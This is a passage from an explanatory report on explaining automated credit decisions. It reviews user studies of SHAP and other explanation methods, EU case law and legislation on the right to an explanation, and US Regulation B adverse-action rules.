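Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled plots, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. People who saw these plots had less confidence that the model was reasonable, so the content of the plots did affect their judgement. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions and no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it.

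Few participants could say what the plots showed. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% accurately described what the score on the axis meant, while 54.6% did not understand it at all. Participants who felt surer of their understanding tended to read the plots more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). Participants read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP plots. This favours interpretable models, though the two groups saw different models as well as different plots.

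*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) cites research in which some users trusted a model more simply because they were given an explanation, even when it was wrong. If a lender tests its refusal letters only by asking customers whether the letters are clear, it could choose ones that satisfy customers but mislead them.

### Better decisions or more agreement

Many studies have reported that explanations help people make better decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with explained advice 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is that much more accurate, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree with it will raise their accuracy.

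Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that most influenced the answer. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, and blindly following the AI on the reviews was not enough to earn the largest ones.

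On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation of the answer made no significant difference (88%), and the same was true in the other two tasks. For the reviews, the researchers also tried explanations written by a person. These did not significantly improve accuracy either, so the poor quality of computed explanations was probably not the main problem.

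Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which the averages don't show. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help.

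Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them answer accurately. On the law questions, 63% of those who saw one type of explanation rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Explanations written by language models seem to have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when its answers came with explanations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Much of the increase in reliance was on questions the AI got wrong. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it is a reason to worry about loan officers who approve a language model's decisions after reading its reasons.

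A single experiment may also be unrepresentative. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed options. People given AI advice with explanations did better on average than people with no help. But in a comparison covering 7,706 participants, explanations added little to the advice itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

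### Learning whether the advice was right

These results may be weak because participants often never find out whether their answers were correct, so they cannot learn when to believe the AI. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies with this in mind. They compared each team of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone.

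Teams that had explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner. Teams that had both did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better partner, but the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This idea is promising but not established. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none assigned it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond the confidence figure.

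Feedback is also hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues caution that delayed feedback makes learning harder. An applicant who acts on an explanation usually has to apply again to find out whether it helped.

### What people expect from an explanation

In *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) surveyed bank employees and the general public. They report that respondents wanted a right to an explanation when a bank refuses credit, along with the criteria and weightings the bank used.

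People who want to know the weightings behind a credit score may not be able to use them. Lui and colleagues report that the American company FICO gives 35% to repayment history, 30% to amounts owed, 15% to the length of someone's credit history, and 10% each to new credit and the mix of credit types. These numbers are easy to understand, but a refused applicant cannot tell from them how their own record compared or how far short they fell.

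The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to each other, and Kaur and colleagues summarise the main conclusions. Everyday explanations are contrastive, which means that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. An applicant might ask why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it. A sufficient answer is that a missed payment took off 3 points when the applicant was only 2 points short of approval.

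The same applicant might instead ask why someone who earns only €2,000 a month got a loan. That person scored 8, with a clean record and four years at the same address. The refused applicant got 2 more points for income, but 3 fewer each for payment history and time at the address. This answer and the earlier one are both correct, but only this one depends on the applicant's time at the address. A SHAP chart that compares the applicant with the average customer may not show the comparison the applicant asked about.

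Explanations are also selective. People pick out a few of the causes, using mental shortcuts to choose them. A missed payment probably seems a more natural reason for refusal than a short time at an address, even when both affect the score. Finally, explanations are social. As in a conversation, a good explainer considers what the listener already knows and answers further questions. Miller also concluded that probabilities and statistical generalisations usually don't help. An applicant who is told that people who move often are more likely to default still doesn't know what went wrong in their own application.

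### Complete or short

Selecting only some of the reasons makes an explanation easier to understand but incomplete. "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" is short and true, but it omits that €1,000 more monthly income, or two more years at the address, would also have been enough. The lender can fit the three-feature scorer's whole calculation into one more sentence, but the 5,050-weight model's calculation is too long for that, so somebody has to decide what to leave out.

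Adding more detail does not reliably solve this problem. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after the fact, but it is what one would expect if the extra numbers overwhelmed participants. Most commercial credit models would need far more than eight weights.

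The conflict also came up when State and colleagues showed typical explanations to experts in European data protection law. In the scenario, a fictional bank refused a loan using a model trained on real German credit records. Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and if-then rules from the program LORE. Acting as the bank's legal adviser, the experts considered whether an average customer could understand and use the explanations. Nine completed the questionnaire, and the researchers also held six interviews.

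The experts generally thought the explanations were hard to understand and lacked important information. One called the individual SHAP chart "too difficult for me". The chart of the whole model did especially badly because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. One expert also suspected it was misleading, since it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of getting a loan.

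Opinions on the counterfactuals were more mixed. One expert thought they would please customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but would not help anyone judge whether the bank had discriminated. Several experts also wanted the bank to justify the decision by giving reasons why it was lawful. European law requires information in an intelligible form, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods met this requirement.

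Nine experts are too few to rank the methods, and only four of them assessed the LORE rules. The study also asked for their opinions but did not test whether they could predict the model's decisions. Still, specialists in this area of law should find such explanations easier to understand than most bank customers do. If the specialists report being confused, a bank has little reason to assume that its customers will understand the explanations.

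### Designs that did better

The most convincing improvement came from the warning in the apartment experiment, which made people's estimates better whether or not they could see the model's weights. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights caught its mistakes as well as those who did not. Estimating first may have helped because people had already looked closely at each apartment, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate before or after seeing the model. A lender could ask loan officers for a provisional decision before showing them the score. Warnings would take more work because the lender would need a way to detect unusual applicants, whereas the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual.

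Bansal and colleagues matched the explanation to the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, participants saw reasons for its answer. When it was unsure, they also saw reasons for the next most likely answer. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have become more doubtful without knowing the right answer.

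*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving explanations only when the user's trust is low, on the theory that a distrustful person is more likely to examine an explanation critically instead of simply accepting it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a staged design that separates the effect of the AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. It argues that different tasks need different kinds of support, and that researchers should measure whether people recover from the AI's errors as well as whether they trust it.

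For customers, the legal experts suggested combining charts with plain text, and one recommended an explanation in layers. The example lender could begin its letter by saying that the missed payment took off 3 points and left the applicant 2 short. One link could lead to the other changes that would have secured the loan, and another to the full formula and the facts on file. One of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study similarly wanted a tool that could follow up on the user's conclusions. Layers would let the lender offer a complete account without showing everyone all of it, but many applicants might never open the second layer, so what goes in the first would still matter. Neither study tested such a design. A proper test would have to check whether applicants who had read the explanation could predict a new decision or spot a wrong entry in their file.

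## The right to an explanation in European Union law

A bank that refuses a loan in the European Union may owe the applicant an explanation under three laws. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers argued for years about whether it contains a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided in February 2025 that it does. The AI Act and a directive on consumer credit have added further rights, each with its own conditions.

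### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR places duties on the controller, meaning whoever determines why and how to use personal data, and gives rights to the data subject, the person the data is about. In the running example, the lender is the controller and the applicant is the data subject.

Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from another source, such as a credit agency. Both require the controller to inform the person without being asked. Article 15 gives people a right of access, which they exercise by request. If the controller makes automated decisions, all three articles require it to disclose this and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and "envisaged consequences" for the person. Under Article 12 the information must be concise, intelligible and in plain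 language.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

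Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation lists the same safeguards as Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede a law's articles. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

### The argument that no such right existed

In 2016 the researchers Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied this in a widely read article of 2017. They distinguished a description of how a system works in general from an explanation of one particular decision, which nobody can give before the system has made it. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

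1. A right to have a particular decision explained could come only from Article 22, from Articles 13 and 14, or from Article 15.
2. Article 22 lists its safeguards, and an explanation is not among them. Recital 71 binds nobody. The omission also looks deliberate, because an earlier draft by the European Parliament had put an explanation in the article itself.
3. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time the controller obtains the data, usually before any decision, so the controller can describe only the system in general.
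4. Article 15 repeats their wording, including "envisaged consequences", which points to the future. It therefore requires the same general description, even when the request comes after a decision.
5. So the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision.

On this view, the example lender could have told the refused applicant only that it considers income, missed payments and years at the current address. It would not have had to explain what had lowered this applicant's score to 4. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi saw this as a defect in the law and wanted legislators to add a right to such an explanation. They also pointed out that courts had read the GDPR's predecessor narrowly. In 2014, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the credit agency SCHUFA to keep its weightings secret.

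Selbst and Powles replied later in 2017 that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" was itself a right to an explanation, even if Article 22 did not include one. They argued that information is meaningful only if it makes sense to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and helps that person use other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that a general description of a system is separate from an explanation of a particular decision. For example, someone who knows the scorer's whole formula and their own three facts can work out exactly why they scored 4.

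That last point is convincing for the three-feature scorer but less so for the model with 5,050 weights, because an applicant could hardly work out a reason from its formula. The appeal to purpose was stronger. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had good evidence about the drafting of Article 22, but their reading of Article 15 depended heavily on the tense of one phrase. Under that reading, people would have had a right to contest decisions without the information needed to do so. The dispute dominated the field, and *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) still calls it the main point of contention in research on explainability under the GDPR.

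### When a score is already a decision

Before the CJEU settled that question, it had to decide who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The case began when SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, called OQ in the judgment, and the lender then refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ took the authority to court.

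If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, nobody could have been required to explain the score. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the effects, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Where a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the agency must give the person the information in Article 15.

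The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. An agency like SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions. The German court had serious doubts about the national law that might have provided one, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the least clear condition was whether a SCHUFA score was a decision, and that the CJEU resolved this by relying on the German court's description of how banks behave. Another court might hear different facts. If an agency sells the example score and a bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants who score below 6, the situation is very close to the one in the judgment. If loan officers look at payslips and approve 30 of the 100, it is much less certain that the score counts as a decision, because the judges set no percentage. Agencies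 now have a reason to collect evidence that their customers often ignore the score.

### What the controller has to explain

The second case concerned the Austrian phone customer, called CK in the judgment, whom an operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The court found its explanation insufficient. The agency had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

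The agency then supplied no further information, but the city council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declared that the agency had done enough. CK went to court again. By this time there were signs that the information already supplied was false as well as incomplete. According to it, CK's credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had found CK unable to afford €10 a month.

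The Viennese court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts receive the same value. The agency was also to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's own, so that CK could check all this. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

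In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU first interpreted the word "meaningful" in Article 15 of the GDPR. Some language versions emphasise that the information must be useful, others that it must be important, and the English and German words can also suggest that it must be intelligible. The court combined these senses. It then considered the purpose of the right. For automated decisions, this is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the result, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court therefore held that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of the result it produced.

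The strongest part of the 2017 argument does not affect this reasoning, because the judges found the right to an explanation in Article 15, not Article 22, and used recital 71 only to interpret Article 15. They agreed with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but did not conclude that all three cover only general descriptions. It is still unclear how much a controller must explain under Article 13, before there is a result to account for.

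The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the process is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used, and the complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The judges had summarised the question as one about an "exhaustive explanation", but their answer does not use the word "exhaustive".

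They also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Russell in 2017, shortly after arguing that the law required no explanation.

For the refused applicant in the running example, a letter along these lines would probably pass:

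> We used your income (€3,000 a month), your one missed payment and your one year at your address. These gave you 6, −3 and 1 points, a total of 4, and you needed 6. You would have got the loan with €1,000 more income a month, with no missed payment, or after two more years at your address.

A single counterfactual might not satisfy EU law, because people must be able to see which data counted towards the decision. The statement "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" can be true without revealing that the lender also considered how long the applicant had lived at their address. A counterfactual is therefore more likely to comply if it comes with a list of the facts used.

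The words "actually applied" also come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The judges said that the agency must explain how it reached the result it actually used. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it weighted the data equally but calculated the score in another way, a more readable letter would not have helped. Some methods of post-hoc explanation might not meet this requirement. If a lender fits a simple formula to its neural network and sends the applicant the formula's weights, it is describing the principles of an imitation, and no CJEU ruling has decided whether that is acceptable. If the lender instead reruns the network with a different income and reports the outcome, it is describing the model that made the decision.

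The judges did not grant CK everything the expert had recommended. They treated checking one's own data for errors as part of the ordinary right of access, and they did not require the agency to give CK other people's scores. A controller that wants to withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

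### Explanations when a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right has a large gap because it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank can avoid it by having a loan officer genuinely reconsider each case. Two newer laws cover some of the decisions it leaves out.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk AI system, meaning the organisation using it, to explain on request a decision it made about a person based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

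Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, on consumer credit, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation, put forward a point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Creditors must tell consumers about these rights. Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and those laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

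| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer | The creditor |
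| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| Main limits | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case | Critical infrastructure, exceptions in other laws, and cases where EU law already gives the same right | Credit outside the directive, such as mortgages and most loans above €100,000 |

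If the example scorer refuses an applicant without human involvement, the GDPR and the directive both apply. If a loan officer reconsiders the score and refuses, only the directive clearly applies. Article 86 could also apply if the weights came from training, but only where no other EU law already provides the right. The directive does not cover an employer that uses an AI ranking to help a manager choose between job candidates, and the GDPR right probably doesn't either, so Article 86 may be the candidates' only route to an explanation. The directive would not have covered CK's case either, because it does not treat an ongoing service with regular payments as credit.

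*Déjà vu?*, a legal comparison of the GDPR and the AI Act, concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR despite their similar wording. One difference is that Article 86 concerns the deployer's whole decision. A bank that weighs a score against an applicant's payslips would have to explain both the role of the score and the main elements of its own judgement.

Nobody yet knows how much detail "main elements" requires. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, says the explanation should enable people to recognise violations of their rights. Its list of what an explanation should cover includes the system's purpose, the specific personal data used, any other inputs, and how the information led to the outcome. This goes beyond the text of Article 86, which does not explicitly require the deployer to list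 the data. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, expect GDPR case law to help fill such gaps. If courts follow the reasoning in CK's case, they will ask what a person needs to contest the decision, which would favour much of BEUC's list.

The AI Act could also recreate the problem that the CJEU solved in the SCHUFA case. The bank must give the explanation, but the company that built the system may be the only one that understands how it produced the score. The Act requires providers to supply instructions on interpreting the output, but this duty starts only in December 2027. Until then, a bank has to secure this information in its contract with the provider.

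### Does Article 86 already apply?

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, gives the same date.

For now, however, the right applies to very little. Article 86 covers only decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, is among the provisions postponed to 2 December 2027. Article 6 also exempts some of the listed systems, so without it a court could not tell which of them count. This would answer an applicant who objected that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and so applies without Article 6.

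The grace period for older, unchanged systems is a second obstacle, because it covers deployers as well as providers. If a bank refuses an applicant in December 2026 using a scoring system already in service, the applicant would face both obstacles. On the most natural reading, Article 86 will give few people an enforceable right before December 2027, and customers of banks with older, unchanged systems may have to wait longer. Credit applicants can use the consumer credit directive in the meantime, but job candidates have no such alternative.

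### The Uber fine

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions have rarely been enforced. In an important recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to an October 2026 summary by the board of European data protection authorities (EDPB), *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers rated them too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were closed.

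The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation passed to the French authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about such decisions. Uber has ended these practices but is appealing against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

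The information part of the case concerns Article 13, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Uber should have told drivers when they joined that software could close their accounts, and roughly on what grounds. This differs from CK's right to an explanation after a decision, although both come from the same phrase about "the logic involved". The EDPB summary does not specify what Uber should have told the drivers, so other companies cannot use it as a template. It also does not divide the fine between the two violations, so the total shows that the authority took the case seriously but gives little indication of what the fine for a poor explanation alone would be.

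Drivers had already won a related case in April 2023, when the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had to explain several automated decisions to them. Uber had argued that its employees were involved in deactivating accounts, but the judges found that it had not shown that their role was more than symbolic. Involving an employee does not take a decision outside Article 22 if the employee has no real influence on it. A bank would face the same difficulty if its loan officers approved every refusal with a click.

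### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The right recognised in CK's case depends on Articles 15 and 22, and the EU is considering changes to the rules on both. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties.

The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people use the right for purposes other than protecting their data, and to make it easier for controllers to prove such purposes. A company could then treat a request from someone preparing a lawsuit as an abuse, even though the CJEU regards contesting a decision as the main purpose of the explanation. Workers have particular reason to worry, since some, including Uber drivers, have used access requests to defend their rights. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026)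 reports that, according to a European Trade Union Institute study, the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

The Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It also wanted to clarify when a decision is "necessary" for a contract. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the same decision.

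The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have softened both changes. By March 2026 a first draft appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council's revised draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right but keeps the point about contracts. It adds that a controller choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. None of these changes would remove the right to an explanation, because a decision necessary for a contract is still an automated decision.

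For access requests, the May draft drops the Commission's test of whether the person has another purpose. The controller would instead have to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit or provoking a refusal to claim compensation. The draft also covers requests made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". That phrase is a problem because a company facing a lawsuit could try to use it against an applicant who is only looking for evidence.

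The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position's main provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but mentions no change to Article 15 or Article 22. The May draft is therefore only a guide to what the governments may want on those articles. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow. For now, the GDPR's text and the CJEU's interpretation of it are unchanged.

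### Matching explanation methods to the law

None of these laws names a method such as SHAP or LIME, so a company must work out which one would satisfy them. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company managers. It finds that each area requires different properties, so a method that suits a manager defending a business decision may be no use to a customer contesting a refusal. It also concludes that existing methods do not fully satisfy the requirements of any area, especially the need to show that an explanation is correct and how confident one can be in it.

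Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to turn such requirements into numbers. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and decided which properties each part of the AI Act demands. For Article 86, their reading of the law requires three things:

- faithfulness, meaning that the explanation names the features that influenced the output and leaves out those that didn't
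- robustness, meaning mainly that similar cases get similar explanations, with resistance to manipulation counting half as much
- brevity, meaning that the explanation uses few features.

They converted each rating to a fraction of 5 and averaged the three groups. SHAP, for instance, got 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for brevity, so its total is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. The table applies their ratings and formula to the methods explained earlier.

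| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the AI Act's other explanation duties, which are the technical documentation and the instructions for deployers. For the technical documentation, Sovrano and colleagues excluded anchors, counterfactuals and LIME before scoring, because those methods explain single cases and the documentation has to describe the whole system.

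The ranking is less solid than its decimal scores make it look, because the ratings are judgements based on the literature. ChatGPT produced the first versions, and the researchers changed every one. The order stayed the same when they made small changes to the legal weights, but they did not test changes to the ratings. The most doubtful rating is SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP was close to random guessing when they used it to judge whether a model responds to a feature. Lowering that mark from 5 to 3 would cut SHAP's total to 0.67 and put anchors first.

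Counterfactuals do badly on robustness because DiCE can give different answers each time it runs, but this may matter less under the GDPR than the ranking implies. If either a higher income or a longer stay at the same address would have secured the loan, both explanations are true, and the lender can give the applicant both. The CJEU suggested that a court could accept this kind of information. A SHAP value of −3 for years at the address is harder to defend as an account of the principles "actually applied", because it depends on which other applicants the lender chose for comparison.

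The method with the highest score would still cover only part of what Article 86 requires. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure, for example whether a loan officer saw the system's score before or after reading the file, and how often officers overrule the system. SHAP cannot compute this from the model because it depends on how the bank's staff work, so Sovrano and colleagues advise combining explanation methods with documentation and human oversight.

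## Explanation duties in other countries

Outside the European Union, laws on automated decisions mostly require specific reasons for a refusal, a general account of the system, a chance to have a person reconsider the case, or some combination of these. American credit law has required reasons since the 1970s, whether a computer or a loan officer makes the decision. Most newer laws apply only if a computer played a large enough part in the decision.

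| Law | Date | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In force since the 1970s | Reasons | Federal agencies, and applicants who sue |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | In force since November 2021 | Explanation on request, right to refuse a fully automated decision | Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities |
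| Quebec's private-sector privacy act, as amended by Law 25 | In force since September 2023 | Reasons on request, human review | Commission d'accès à l'information |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | Information about the decision, human review | The data protection regulator |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Account of results and criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT |
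| California's rules on automated decisions | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Account of the system, opt-out or human appeal | California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorney general |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Description of the decision, human review | The attorney general alone |

### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. The statement of reasons must be "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Under the regulation's text, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, citing internal standards or a failure to reach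 the qualifying score is "insufficient". The example lender could not simply write that the applicant scored 4 and needed 6.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is similar to the CJEU's later requirement that a controller explain the principles "actually applied". If the lender refuses someone automatically because of a past bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. The duty therefore extends to blacklists and other business rules that a published scoring formula would leave out. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

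The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders that rely on credit agencies to disclose any credit score they used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. But listing those factors does not satisfy the duty to state the lender's own reasons.

The commentary requires accurate reasons but little detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender also does not have to give a particular number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help.

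### Two lawful letters about one score

To explain a score, a lender has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. That average is taken over all applicants in one method, and over applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark in the other.

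The table below shows both methods applied to the refused applicant, with the same averages for all applicants as in the SHAP example. Suppose the applicants who only just pass are mostly people who have recently moved for work. On average, they earn €3,250, have missed 0.2 payments and have lived at their address for half a year.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
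|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 7 | −1 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Years at the address | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

A lender that gives two reasons will name length of residence and missed payments if it compares the applicant with all applicants, but missed payments and income if it compares the applicant with those who just passed. The second comparison leaves out length of residence because the applicant has lived at the same address for longer than the typical person who just passed. The commentary forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, but which reasons are principal depends on the method, which the lender chooses.

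For this scorer, the differences in the table are exactly the attributions SHAP would give with the same comparison groups. A neural network does not award separate points for each factor, so its owner has to estimate each factor's contribution. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce results "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it does not explain how to judge similarity when the model has no points to compare. A lender could argue that SHAP qualifies but would still have to show that the resulting reasons were accurate, which is difficult for a complicated model.

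### The circulars on complex models

The CFPB issued two circulars about this problem. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, so a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving them.

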